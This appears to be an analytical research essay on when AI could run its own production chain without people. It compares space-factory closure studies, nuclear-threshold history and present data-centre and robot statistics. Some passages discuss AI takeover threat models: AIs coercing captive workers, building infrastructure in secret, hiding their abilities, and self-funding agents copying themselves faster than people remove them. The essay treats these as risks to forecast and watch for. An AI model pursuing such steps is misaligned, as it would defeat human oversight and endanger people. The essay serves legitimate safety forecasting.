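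Becoming self-sufficient in the last few percent of materials can require processing much more raw material than all the rest. Freitas and Gilbreath estimated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own machinery. To supply more than 90 percent of its own materials, it would need between 2 and 14 kilograms. To supply 100 percent, it would need 45 kilograms if the design used only 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 if it used the 84 elements found in American industry. They concluded that it might be more economical to stop at 90 to 95 percent and import the rest from Earth.

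Chips are the hardest part for machines to make without people. In 2016 Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, described a 3D printer that could print its own plastic parts but not its metal rods, motors, sensors or electronics. A modern chip factory costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 complex physical and chemical processes, and Ellery considered it totally infeasible as part of a self-copying system. Ellery also looked at alternatives such as vacuum tubes, which might be enough for a lunar digger but could not run today's AI models.

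*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) agrees that nearly full closure is "vastly easier" than full closure, and for the same reason. It still aims for full closure eventually, because a growing industry needs more imports every year. The paper calculates that within a few decades even tiny computer chips would become too expensive to launch in the quantities required. It also argues that a single factory need not make everything. One laboratory on the Moon could make chips for all the others, much as industries on Earth supply one another. Similarly, AI would need closure across the chain as a whole, but any one site could depend on the rest.

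Unlike a lunar factory, the AI production chain on Earth already has parts closure as long as people work in it, because the world economy makes all the parts. The main input it cannot supply itself is human labour. A technician who knows the right settings for one machine in a chip factory is, in effect, a vitamin part.

### Endurance

A system with incomplete closure can keep going for a while on what it has in stock. Endurance is the length of that time. Turyshev calculates it for each essential material as

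Θ = (S − S_min) / D,

where S is the stock, S_min is the smallest amount the system can work with, and D is the yearly shortfall between what it uses and what it makes. Whichever essential item runs out first sets the limit for the whole system.

Suppose each robot in a fleet weighs 200 kilograms. The robots and their factories can make all of a new robot except 2 kilograms of chips and bearings, which come from outside. When outside supplies stop, the fleet has 10,000 kilograms of these parts in stock, enough for 5,000 robots. If 1,000 robots wear out every year, the fleet stays at full strength for five years. After that it cannot replace any robots, and it shrinks until too few are left to do the work.

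Closure in this example is 99 percent by mass, but the fleet still depends on imported parts. Cutting these to 1 kilogram per robot would raise closure to 99.5 percent and endurance to ten years, but the fleet would still fail when the stock ran out. Without that cut, if production rose by 20 percent a year, the stock would run out in less than four years.

Turyshev makes the same point about settlements. A factory that is 99 percent local by mass can still depend completely on the other 1 percent, which may be electronics, seals, catalysts or drugs. Turyshev would not call a settlement with that kind of dependence self-sustaining, and would instead say how many years it could last without resupply. In one example, a plant makes 100 tonnes of equipment a year, enough to meet all local demand, but still imports 16.1 tonnes of process materials and support annually. Outside expertise, software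 checks and calibration standards also count as support if the settlement cannot do without them.

How hard the last 1 percent would be for AI is disputed, but a gap in closure only matters if the AIs cannot fill it in time. Turyshev requires that a habitat detect, isolate and repair a fault before its reserves run out, and a similar comparison applies to missing parts. The AIs in the example would meet Cotra's definition from the day everyone died if they could learn to make the missing 2 kilograms, and build the equipment to do it, within four years, but not if this took them six. Two robot fleets with identical closure and stocks could therefore differ in whether they needed people, depending on how quickly the AIs controlling them could learn, and an inspector could not detect that difference from a complete list of parts.

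### Four hard cases

These distinctions help with systems that look independent in one respect or another.

| Case | Operate | Repair | Expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre that runs unattended for a year | Yes, for that building | No | No |
| AIs directing a thousand coerced labourers | Only with the labourers | Only with the labourers | Only with the labourers |
| Agent that pays its own server bills | Its own software | At most its own software | More copies, on rented machines |
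| Automation that finances itself | Can pay for it | Can pay for it | Can pay for it |

The unattended data centre gets through the year by switching to spare equipment whenever something breaks. It makes none of its own parts, and if it draws power from the grid, human crews still keep it running. Spares are also a poor substitute for repair. Turyshev considers 20 machines that each fail about once in 30 years. For a 99 percent chance of getting through five years without supplies, their owner needs eight spares, or only one if the owner can repair a failed machine in about five weeks. Turyshev also notes that a period without deliveries is evidence only about that period, unless the system replaced its equipment and refilled its reserves during that time.

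The coerced labourers are a harder case, because they and the AIs together might be able to do everything. If the labourers do work that the machines cannot, the AIs fail Cotra's definition, since the system would stop when the labourers died. Even if nobody killed them, the thousand captives would have to be fed and, as they aged, replaced. Cotra discusses coercion as a route to self-sufficiency, in which AIs might manipulate or force people into building the infrastructure the AIs need, perhaps in secret, and afterwards do without them.

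Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, discuss software agents that pay their own way. An agent of this kind earns money online, keeps it in a cryptocurrency wallet and spends it on computing. It breaks even when its expected revenue E[R] covers its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries.

To break even, an agent must earn enough to cover its costs, including the cost of failed attempts. In an early example of such earnings, reported in 2025, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. An agent that only breaks even still depends on its host, who can shut it down however much money it has. At the next level, an agent copies itself to other providers and survives if new copies appear faster than people remove them. At the highest level, it can also test and install changes to its own code.

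Even at that level, the agent would own no power station and make no chips. It could do without any particular person, but it would still need people to keep the servers running and buy what it sells. If everyone died, it would last about as long as the data centres it rented. Qu and colleagues' term "self-sovereign" fits its legal and financial position better than its physical one.

Economists use "self-sustaining" in another sense. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation could pay for itself without workers' savings. They call this point breakaway, and it comes when savings from capital income and from the income of "artificial labour" (AI and robots that do human work) cover the cost of maintaining the automated system and automating further. Suppose an economy earns 100, of which 40 goes to the owners of capital,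 30 to the owners of artificial labour and 30 to workers. If the owners save half their income, they have 35 to invest. If upkeep and further automation cost 33, the economy has passed breakaway, even though workers still earn 30 for work that it uses.

Edhan and Hellman say that breakaway can come while production still has tasks that require people, and that an almost fully automated economy might still need workers' savings. More automation can strengthen breakaway even while reducing output, if it shifts enough income to the owners of the machines. Their model can show when automation could pay for its own repair and expansion, but not when machines could do that work. In its benchmark equation, the economy still produces something with no human labour as long as some tasks are automated, so it has already reached adequacy in Cotra's sense.

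### Control without independence

AIs that commanded a thousand captive workers might already have taken over the world. If so, watching only for self-sufficiency would raise the alarm too late. Cotra agrees it is plausible that AI could take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. She responds that different milestones suit different purposes, and that "we certainly shouldn't wait" for obvious self-sufficiency before putting alignment and control measures in place.

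She still has reasons to prefer forecasting self-sufficiency over takeover. It is easier to define, since takeover could mean many things. It is also directly connected to human extinction, because AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would be killing themselves too. But an AI might still kill people if it wrongly believed it could manage without them, or if it did not care about its own survival.

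Cotra also finds the definition useful for thinking about near-term takeover attempts. A model that tried to seize power soon would need to take steps towards greater self-sufficiency, and people could watch for those steps.

She does not rank the milestones by their importance for policy, but her concession implies that weaker ones may matter more. Research parity is an obvious candidate, because she expects it before any of the production milestones and it could speed up everything that follows. Another is a sharp fall in the number of people still needed, even if that number stays well above zero. Mohseni's bargaining argument works only if the people an AI needs are free to refuse. A thousand workers would be much easier to guard and coerce than tens of millions in many countries, and everyone else would have lost their bargaining power even though AI still needed human labour to survive.

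## Nuclear programmes without a clear first test

The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in the open air, before it had an arsenal, and the bomb worked. Few later programmes gave foreign governments such a clear event to detect. Israel built weapons and never openly tested one. India set off a nuclear device in 1974 but probably did not start making weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1993 that North Korea probably had one or two bombs, thirteen years before the country's first test, which largely failed. The end of AI's dependence on people could be just as hard to date, since companies might keep employing workers whom AI could already replace.

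### Months from a decision

In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) describe a state's position by how long it would need to build a bomb after deciding to. A nuclear threshold state has deliberately reached the point where it could acquire at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months, and has stopped there, at least for now. Hedging is the broader strategy of acquiring the means to make a bomb without making one. A country with nuclear latency has similar technology, but acquired it through nuclear power or other work, without intending to gain the means to make a bomb.

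| Status | What the state has | Time still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical capacity, not aimed at weapons | More than 2 years |
| Hedging | A deliberate option that it can still reverse | More than 6 months |
| Threshold | A programme for bomb material, basic weapon design and delivery | 3 to 6 months |
| Device nearly ready | Separate parts for a crude first weapon | Weeks |
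| Weapons almost ready | Cores and explosive packages, stored apart | Hours to days |
| Deliverable weapons | Assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft | None |

The scale combines time with intent, which can place a country at different levels. Japan has been able to separate plutonium since the 1970s and could probably build weapons within months, so by time alone it would be at or near the threshold. But Levite and Dalton see little public evidence that it plans to build them, which makes it latent by intent. Iran is a clearer case because, until its enrichment plants were bombed in 2025, it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, which had no plausible civilian use. In 2024 a former head of its atomic agency compared the programme to a set of car parts, saying Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, each for its own purpose.

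A threshold state needs progress in five areas: fissile material, weapon design, delivery vehicles, a military able to handle the weapons, and a strategy for using its position. Analysts mostly measure fissile material, which is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A bomb cannot work without it, only specialised plants can make it, and inspectors can weigh it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", enough for a simple first bomb. The agency's routine inspections cover only nuclear material and related work, and no other international body has a mandate to check the remaining four areas.

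Levite and Dalton warn that estimates based on material alone can be very misleading. A state that hides its work will probably take longer than one that openly rushes. Scientists inside a programme have usually never built a bomb, so they may underestimate the difficulty. Iraqi scientists apparently promised Saddam Hussein a technically impossible pace. Foreign experts tend to judge by their own countries' programmes, as the CIA did in the 1940s.

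### Israel and the last wire

According to Cohen's *Crossing the Threshold*, Israel could have carried out a full nuclear test in the second half of 1966, but Prime Minister Levi Eshkol ruled it out. "Do you think that the world would congratulate us for our achievement?" he used to ask. A test might provoke Egypt into war, he feared, and it would break his promise to Washington that Israel would not "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East before another country did.

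In February 1967 several Israeli sources told the American embassy that their country was six to eight weeks from a bomb, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*. Hughes, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, assessed this claim in a memo of 9 March, *Nuclear Developments* (1967). American inspectors had seen no plutonium extraction plant at Israel's Dimona reactor site in April 1966, but Hughes pointed out that Israel had since had enough time to install one. He still doubted the claim, because he thought the problems of warhead design made it unlikely that Israel could shorten an estimated two years without help. However, he could not rule out a small stockpile of untested devices.

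About eleven weeks later, as Egyptian troops massed in Sinai before the Six-Day War, Israeli teams assembled their few nuclear cores into improvised but working bombs. The two-year estimate was badly wrong, while the embassy's sources were off by perhaps a month or two. Cohen found no sign that politicians or generals had ordered the work. The project's leaders went ahead because they could not imagine doing nothing in such a crisis.

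American officials were slow to recognise Israel's progress. In January 1968 the State Department's official view was that Israel had "not embarked on a program to produce a nuclear weapon", according to *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006). The CIA drafted an estimate that Israel did have nuclear weapons, but the estimate drew on the views of the physicist Edward Teller, who had described his views as conjecture based on his Israeli contacts, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

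Levite and Dalton write that by 1968 American intelligence considered Israel able to finish a weapon by connecting the "last wires". The record in Cohen and Burr is more tentative. They quote an April 1969 memo in which Joseph Sisco, a State Department official, raised the possibility that Israel was at the "last wire" stage, with every component ready and only final assembly and testing left. That September, more than two years after Israel first had a bomb, officials still wrote only that it "might very well now have a nuclear bomb".

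One of the best clues that Israel had the bomb came from a disagreement over what it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons. In November 1968 Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador, told the Pentagon official Paul Warnke that a country introduced them only when it had tested and declared them. Warnke had assumed that possessing them was enough. He later recalled that Rabin's definition made him realise Israel already had the bomb.

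President Nixon and Golda Meir, Eshkol's successor, settled the matter privately in September 1969. According to Cohen's *Israel*, their understanding was that Israel would not test its weapons, advertise them or threaten anyone with them, and the United States would tolerate them. Both governments have since had a reason to prevent a test.

### India and North Korea

India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The yield was disappointing, perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons, and Indian scientists thought they would need another test before they could rely on a weapon. Levite and Dalton think India probably stayed at the threshold until it began manufacturing weapons in the late 1980s or early 1990s. *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status* (Hamidi 2025) cites Itty Abraham, who prefers a date of around 1986, when India could have used nuclear weapons in a war. India tested again in 1998 and declared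 itself a nuclear weapon state, but its engineers then needed several months to a year or more to produce a usable force. Depending on the definition, India became a nuclear power between 1974 and 1999.

Pakistan tested a few weeks after India in 1998, but many analysts date its first bomb to about 1990. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) says that Pakistan's own scientists and leaders were unsure what they had until the tests. If so, even a spy with access to every file in the programme could not have been sure before then.

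American intelligence made the opposite mistake with North Korea. As late as 1983 the CIA saw no basis for believing that the country had the facilities or materials for a bomb. In November 1993 a National Intelligence Estimate gave a "better than even" chance that it already had one or two, because it had supposedly extracted enough plutonium. By 2002 the CIA had dropped the caveat and told Congress that the North had one weapon and possibly two.

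North Korea first tested a bomb in October 2006. *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* (Hymans, 2010) gives the yield as between 0.2 and 1 kiloton, by far the lowest of any country's first test. In May 2008 North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of technical documents, which reportedly showed that it had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992. In the 1993 estimate, analysts therefore seem to have both overestimated how much plutonium North Korea had and wrongly assumed that a state with enough plutonium would have a working bomb.

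North Korea's second test, in 2009, was bigger, though one geologist concluded that the bomb had again failed to detonate correctly. The country tested four more times between 2013 and 2017, and the last explosion was several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Hamidi describes North Korea's arsenal as small but growing. The failed 2006 test was good evidence that North Korea did not yet have a reliable weapon, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting when it would have one.

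### The flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a flash over the southern ocean that looked like one. Aircraft searched for debris and found none, so chemists, unlike in 1949, had nothing to date or analyse. Officials in Washington argued over whether the flash was caused by a bomb or a meteoroid.

Scholars still disagree. Hymans and Gratias find considerable circumstantial evidence that South Africa carried out a secret test. Hamidi attributes the test to Israel, but calls it "alleged" in one place and treats it as fact in another. Hymans also mentions the possibility that the two countries tested together. If they did, Israel is no longer historians' best example of a nuclear-armed state that never tested a weapon.

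South Africa had already shown that the usual steps need not come in order. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. It gave up the test under pressure from both countries, then secretly built a handful of weapons.

Hymans thinks a secret test is no longer possible, because sensors around the world can now detect even an explosion as small as North Korea's first. That should prevent another dispute like the one over Vela. It also means that a state that wants to hide its arsenal today has to build it without testing.

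### A test or a bomb's worth of material

Outsiders usually cannot see a secret arsenal, so they rely on a measurable proxy. Hymans compares the two main proxies, a first nuclear test and a significant quantity of fissile material, and prefers the test.

Hymans defends the test as the threshold partly because an explosion of several kilotons is hard to dispute, whereas an estimate of hidden plutonium takes a lot of guesswork and is open to political pressure, as the claims about Iraq before the 2003 war showed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, defines a nuclear weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1967. A government that wants to deter enemies has a reason to show them that its bomb works. Hymans also worries that with a lower threshold, states that had only acquired some uranium could claim to be nuclear powers,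 and Japan, which already has enough material for thousands of bombs, might accept a status it never chose.

History mostly supports him. Of the ten states that Hymans and Gratias count as having acquired nuclear weapons, they think only Israel almost certainly did so without testing first. But in 2010 Hymans thought Pakistan had probably done the same, and whether South Africa did depends on what the flash of 1979 was. Waiting for a test would have missed one to three of the ten programmes.

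To reduce these misses, Hymans proposes studying why states test. He suggests that programmes run by civilians will almost always test before they deploy weapons, while programmes run by the military sometimes will not. Soldiers tend to favour offensive strategies, and skipping the test preserves surprise, which matters most to a state planning to strike first. But soldiers also want to know that their weapons work, so military programmes will often test too. By his count, every civilian programme tested first, as did three or four of the six military ones. Where a military programme has enough material for a bomb, he would still call the state non-nuclear but add an asterisk.

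Israel is the most important case for the hypothesis, and Hymans's count works only if its programme was military. But Cohen describes the programme as strictly under civilian and scientific control, with a budget separate from the rest of the defence establishment and generals who had little interest in running it. If Cohen is right, the clearest example of a state that skipped the test had a civilian programme, which counts against the hypothesis. Asking about motives still seems useful, and Eshkol's are well documented, but who runs the programme may be the wrong question.

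One argument for using a marker earlier than a first test is that a country can use a nuclear weapon without testing it. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having tested that design. Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, argued in 1979 that a warning is useful only if it leaves time to act, and that if a government could use nuclear weapons within days or hours of deciding to, "in effect it has them". Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, said that if Iran went to the nuclear threshold and stopped there, he did not know how anyone could verify that it had not assembled a weapon.

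Hymans answers that American intelligence discovered the untested Israeli and Pakistani weapons very soon after the fact. This seems too generous in Israel's case. According to a National Security Archive summary (2006), Israel had a device by 1967, but American officials reached their conclusions about its bomb only in 1968 and 1969. Hymans and Gratias argue more convincingly that a state would have to be almost insanely reckless to start a nuclear war with weapons it had never tested.

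The dispute is partly about what the marker is for. A historian who wants an accurate record of which states had the bomb in a given year should probably use tests. A government trying to prevent a bomb needs an earlier marker and will have to accept more false alarms.

In 2012 the United States and Israel disagreed over which marker to use for Iran. President Obama's limit was an actual weapon, while Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, set his at 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, which Iran could have enriched further into enough for a bomb within one to two months. Hymans and Gratias sided with Obama. They argued that Iran lacked the conditions that had let Israel keep its secret, such as American complicity and access to data from French tests, and that Iran habitually tested its missiles before deploying them. Iran had still not built a weapon when Israel and the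 United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and began broader attacks in February 2026, and nobody found out whether Hymans and Gratias were right.

### Measuring AI in the same way

Levite and Dalton's measure applies quite well to AI. A threshold AI would still rely on people but could become independent of them within a known time, T. As with the robot fleet that runs short of chips and bearings, the AI already meets Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency if T is shorter than its endurance. Wohlstetter's argument is also a reason to compare T with R, the time people would need to notice and respond.

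Suppose that the AI needs three years to fill the gaps (T), its stocks of parts last two years, and governments need four years to agree on a response and carry it out. The AI still depends on people, because if they all vanished, it would run out of parts a year before it had filled the gaps. But if people kept supplying it during those three years, it would become independent a year before governments could stop it. T would also differ between the two situations, just as a state's timetable for building a bomb depends on whether it rushes or hides the work. Human suppliers would make the AI's work easier, but it might need longer if it had to conceal what it was doing.

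Analysts of AI could make both errors that the nuclear cases illustrate. They could repeat the North Korean mistake by treating an early marker, such as a factory where robots assemble other robots, as proof of independence. The robots might still need imported chips or a technician who knows the right settings. A production chain that had run from mine to chip for years without people would be much stronger evidence, but it might appear long after AI had become able to manage alone. It might never appear if companies kept some staff or an AI saw no advantage in revealing what it could do.

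The idea of a decision applies less well to AI. Eshkol could forbid a test, and a threshold state has leaders who can order a bomb. AI companies and their suppliers are automating for profit, and none of them needs to intend for AI to manage without people. In Levite and Dalton's terms, AI would then become independent by latency, as a by-product of other work. Hymans's advice to study motives would apply to these companies as much as to any AI.

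The biggest difference is that a bomb requires fissile material, and AI independence has no known equivalent. Inspectors who could be sure that a state had no plutonium or highly enriched uranium would also know that it had no bomb. Inspectors could count advanced chips too, but they would learn how much AI there is and little about whether machines could replace the people who make the chips. An independent AI would have to be able to run a chip factory without people, but inspectors cannot weigh or count that ability. If the robots and machines were already in place, a new model might supply what was missing without any new equipment to count.

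## Signs in data centres, factories and robot fleets

The AI production chain has no fissile material to detect, so anyone watching it has to rely on ordinary industrial facts, such as how many technicians a data centre employs or who replaces a robot's worn motors. The table groups the main signs by ability.

| Ability | Sign | State in late 2026 | What could make it mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | Staff per megawatt of data centre | About one permanent job per four megawatts at Abilene | Denser chips lower it without any automation |
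| Operate | Time between human interventions | Hard to establish even for driverless taxis | Cleaning and towing may not count as interventions |
| Operate | Sites run from a distance | Routine for driverless taxis | The workers may only have moved |
| Repair | Robots that service servers or chip-making tools | Supervised trials on servers | Trials start with the easiest jobs |
| Repair | Time between robot failures, and who fixes the robots | No industry-wide figure appears to exist | Owners may replace broken robots instead of repairing them |
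| Expand | Labour per megawatt built | About five person-years | Prefabrication moves the work to another site |
| Expand | Robots produced | About 20,000 humanoids in six months | Many of them perform or collect data |
| Expand | Share of robot parts made without people | No known figure | A tiny missing share can stop production |

### Running a site with fewer people

At Abilene, an estimated 300 permanent jobs for a planned 1.2 gigawatts works out to one job for every four megawatts. Staff per megawatt would fall if machines took over the running of data centres, but it could also fall without any automation. If new racks drew twice as much power as old ones and each technician still looked after the same number of racks, it would halve. Staff per rack is a safer measure, provided it includes contractors, whom a count of permanent jobs leaves out.

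A company can also empty a mine, port or power plant of operators by moving them to a control room elsewhere. The site looks automated from the road, but it may need nearly as many people as before. Remote operation still suggests that AI could replace the operators next, because once a job consists of reading a screen and pressing buttons, an AI agent can attempt it without a robot.

The time a site runs without human intervention is a more direct measure, but it depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. A power plant might go a month without an operator's command while cleaners, inspectors and fuel deliveries arrive every day. A useful log would have to record everyone who did something the plant needed, including fuel delivery drivers.

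### Robots that repair

Meta has been testing robots on several maintenance jobs, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarises a WIRED investigation. A pair of two-armed robots has been practising cable swaps in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They are slower than human technicians and work under supervision. A robotic arm restarts servers, and machines at a site in Ohio remove and reinsert components. One Meta worker thought a successful cable-swapping robot could eliminate up to 80 percent of the work in some roles.

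Meta's older robots, which move server racks and track inventory, operate at several sites. The inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their grayscale cameras cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one. Staff have to move some machines between buildings by hand. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots cannot do the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems require. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that she had seen "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

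Because of the GB300 problem, a robot that mastered the cabling in today's data centres could be unable to work in the next one. Designers can also make the job easier. In September 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News, SoftBank announced a server rack with no cables, so that robots could install servers and swap faulty ones. If many operators bought racks like this, robots might take over the work without their hands getting any better. An observer who tracked only the robots would miss that, so rack design is also a sign to track.

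Google has also shown video of robots at work in one of its data centres, according to Data Center Dynamics. Hyperscale Data, a smaller operator, plans to deploy 30 humanoid robots at its Michigan campus at first and eventually 143, with assembly due to start in the third quarter of 2026, according to Humanoid.guide's *Hyperscale Data plans OPR-R2 humanoid robot deployment*. If the stated price of $13.4 million covers all 143, each robot costs about $94,000. An order like this shows that a company is willing to pay for robots, but the number of jobs they finish without a technician's help matters more for repair.

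Chip-making tools are probably a harder test. Lee expects that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people largely to fix machines, including at night, though he admits he does not know the industry well. If he is right, a chip factory's headcount mostly measures how much repair work machines cannot yet do, and robots that carry wafers around the building are nothing new. But headcount also changes with the business cycle and the number of factories, so TSMC could automate much of its maintenance and still hire thousands of people for new plants.

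The robots themselves also break, which is one of Lee's reasons for doubting humanoids. Suppose a robot fails after every 40 hours of use and each repair takes eight hours of labour. A fleet with 1,000 robots running at any moment would then need 200 repairers working at the same time. If the robots ran for 2,000 hours between failures, it would need only four. Better motors could therefore cut the number of people needed for repairs by a factor of fifty, even if robots still couldn't repair each other.

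A robot that can repair other robots would matter more than these figures suggest, because it could also take over the last four jobs. Even unreliable robots might then be enough. Lee grants that an AI needing only about a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with ones that broke down once a week, by constantly repairing or replacing them.

### Building more

CSIS's labour forecast gives a baseline of about five person-years of construction work per megawatt of new data centre. That figure should fall as machines take over building work, but it also depends on the buildings' design. According to CSIS, an AI data centre needs far more electricians' time per megawatt than an ordinary one, because it requires precise wiring and more backup equipment. Labour per megawatt could therefore rise even if builders automated the digging.

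Some construction robots already work on AI sites. DEWALT, a tool maker, and August Robotics have built one that drills holes in floors. According to the makers' figures in Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations*, it drilled more than 90,000 holes with 99.97 percent accuracy in a trial with a large data centre company, worked up to ten times faster than usual, and saved roughly 80 weeks across ten projects. *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) reports that machines from Built Robotics are helping to build the solar power supply for Hyperion, Meta's largest data centre project. Each of these machines does one repetitive job, and the time saved does not show that the sites could have been built without electricians or pipefitters.

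Humanoids are the most publicised robots. Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026), and American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI shipped at most a few hundred each. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Smart Analytics Global estimates about 19,100 for the same period, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026).

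The two firms roughly agree on the number of robots but seem to disagree on how they are used. Counterpoint found that more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 13 percent to manufacturing, and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. That puts about 4,000 robots in factories and warehouses. The other firm found that more than 70 percent went to industrial and commercial applications, according to TechNode (2026). Both could be right, because renting out robots as entertainers is a commercial application, and one of the best-selling models, from the Chinese company AgiBot, is popular with Chinese firms that do this. The "industrial and commercial" category is therefore too broad to be of much use here.

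Ordinary industrial robots, most of which are fixed in place, outnumber humanoids by more than a hundred to one. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025 and that the number in use rose by 9 percent to 5 million. These figures imply that about 190,000 robots, or 4 percent of the stock, went out of service during the year, which is close to the rate of wear in Turyshev's space settlement. Factories installed about three robots for each one they lost, but they relied on human staff to do it. The average is now 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66. Even South Korea, which has the highest ratio at 1,066 per 10,000, has more than nine employees for each robot.

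The federation also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Many of these machines carry things from one place to another, a job that people working beside fixed robots often do.

Robots building robots would be a stronger sign of expansion than either total. Humanoids have moved closer to this in 2026. Counterpoint Research reports that AgiBot's G2 robots work in groups on production lines for consumer electronics and car components, and that Galbot, another Chinese maker, has tested a robot on the battery company CATL's production lines. This work is relevant because robots also contain electronics and batteries. But the first robot factory with robots on its assembly line will probably get more attention than it deserves, because assembly is one of the last steps. The source of the parts matters more, as it does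 for the fleet that imports 2 kilograms of chips and bearings per robot, and manufacturers do not seem to publish the share of parts they make without people.

### Two watch-lists

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty, and his median estimate is fifty years. Both have said what would change their minds. Their interviewer asked what they would expect to see in the next two or three years if the ten-year forecast were on track.

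Cotra would first want a graph of the quality of robotic hands and the rate at which factories make humanoid robots. She would also ask whether engineers could build a great hand for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle is mainly cost, which tends to fall with experience. Otherwise, a great hand still requires a new invention. For the software, she would follow robotics benchmarks and demonstrations like Google DeepMind's, in which robots cope with small disturbances. If the software did not progress, she would forecast a later date for this route.

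Her last item is automation in the production chain. She suggests finding out how physically automated TSMC and each step of power production are, and recording which tasks people do and which robots do. If her forecast is right, robots should take over more of these tasks over the next few years.

Lee agrees with most of this, but puts particular weight on the cost of humanoids and how easily their owners can repair them. He cares somewhat less about hands, because if robots were cheap and reliable, people could redesign machines with bigger knobs that clumsy hands could use. His caution comes partly from his experience with Starship, a company whose small delivery robots he saw on a university campus. They seemed to work very well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were not everywhere, and he could not say exactly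 why.

Cotra and Lee disagree over which kind of robot to watch. Lee calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine". He expects most automation to pair specialised machines with people, so he thinks companies would expand by adding more of both. On this view, a boom in specialised robots, with few humanoids, would be evidence that people will remain essential. A steady rise in humanoids that could take over one job after another would be evidence that automation might reach 100 percent after a decade or so.

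Cotra would count any automation that takes over more of the chain as a sign, whatever the robots look like. She expects AI to learn physical work much as it learned intellectual work. Narrow programs for arithmetic and chess came first, and broadly trained models later learned coding, essay writing and conversation at around the same time. Mining, building power plants and repairing robots would need that kind of breadth. But she accepts that Lee may be right about the last stage of automation, which might require full humanoids or something more exotic.

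The two signs may apply to different stages of the decline. Suppose the chain needs 20 million people and specialised machines take over 99 percent of every job. That leaves 200,000 people, with no rise in humanoid shipments, Lee's canary. Anyone concerned about human bargaining power would want to know about the first 19.8 million, and humanoid shipments would not help them. For anyone asking whether the number can reach zero, the better sign is general-purpose robots, humanoid or not. If the chain also grew a hundredfold, it would employ 20 million people again, and total employment would not show the change.

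Lee said that a rapid takeoff in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have since nearly quadrupled in a year. By his own test, this should move him towards Cotra's view, but probably only a little, because most of the robots are not doing a human worker's job and shipment figures don't measure how often they break.

Neither list covers one route to AI independence, which Cotra takes seriously but Lee doubts could come quickly. Very capable AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. It could then do without humanoid robots and chip factories, and none of the signs in the table would reveal this.

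### People still needed

Cotra would like to replace all these partial signs with a single number, the answer to "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?" The remaining people would be the smallest group that could keep the AI production chain from eventually stopping.

The number of people AI still needs would reveal more than a count of robots, because the two can change independently. A million extra humanoids in theme parks would not reduce the number of people needed. More reliable motors, racks without cables or a better model for existing robots could all reduce it without adding any robots. The number also directly affects who has leverage, since a small group is easier to coerce than a large one. Cotra adds that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, willing defectors could also be enough to support a takeover.

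The number of people the supply chain needs is difficult to measure. Payrolls overstate it if machines could do some of the employees' work, and a company's payroll leaves out the people at its suppliers, and at their suppliers. The number also depends on how long the chain has to keep running. Let N(t) be the smallest number of people who would have to stay at work for the chain to still be running after a time t. For one hour, N might be very small. Over a month, data centres and power stations would need repairs. Over several years, the chain would need quartz miners, because wafer makers would use up their quartz crucibles. A chain that could run indefinitely without people would have N(t) = 0 for every t, at least until it reached the physical limits that Cotra allows for.

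A statement that AI needs only 10,000 people means little without a time period. A company could truthfully report that a site had needed nobody for 90 days, even though the same site might need a few hundred people over a year and depend on millions over twenty years.

Skills and location also matter. Cotra has asked about a chain that runs on a thousand unskilled people wearing head cameras and earpieces, who do whatever the AI tells them. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society like this a decade or more before robots could do everything themselves, though he expects it would take tens of millions of people across many sites. A thousand experts whose knowledge the AI lacks would have much more leverage than a thousand people it could replace with anyone. A good count would therefore record how long it would take to train each person's replacement.

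### Waymo as a worked case

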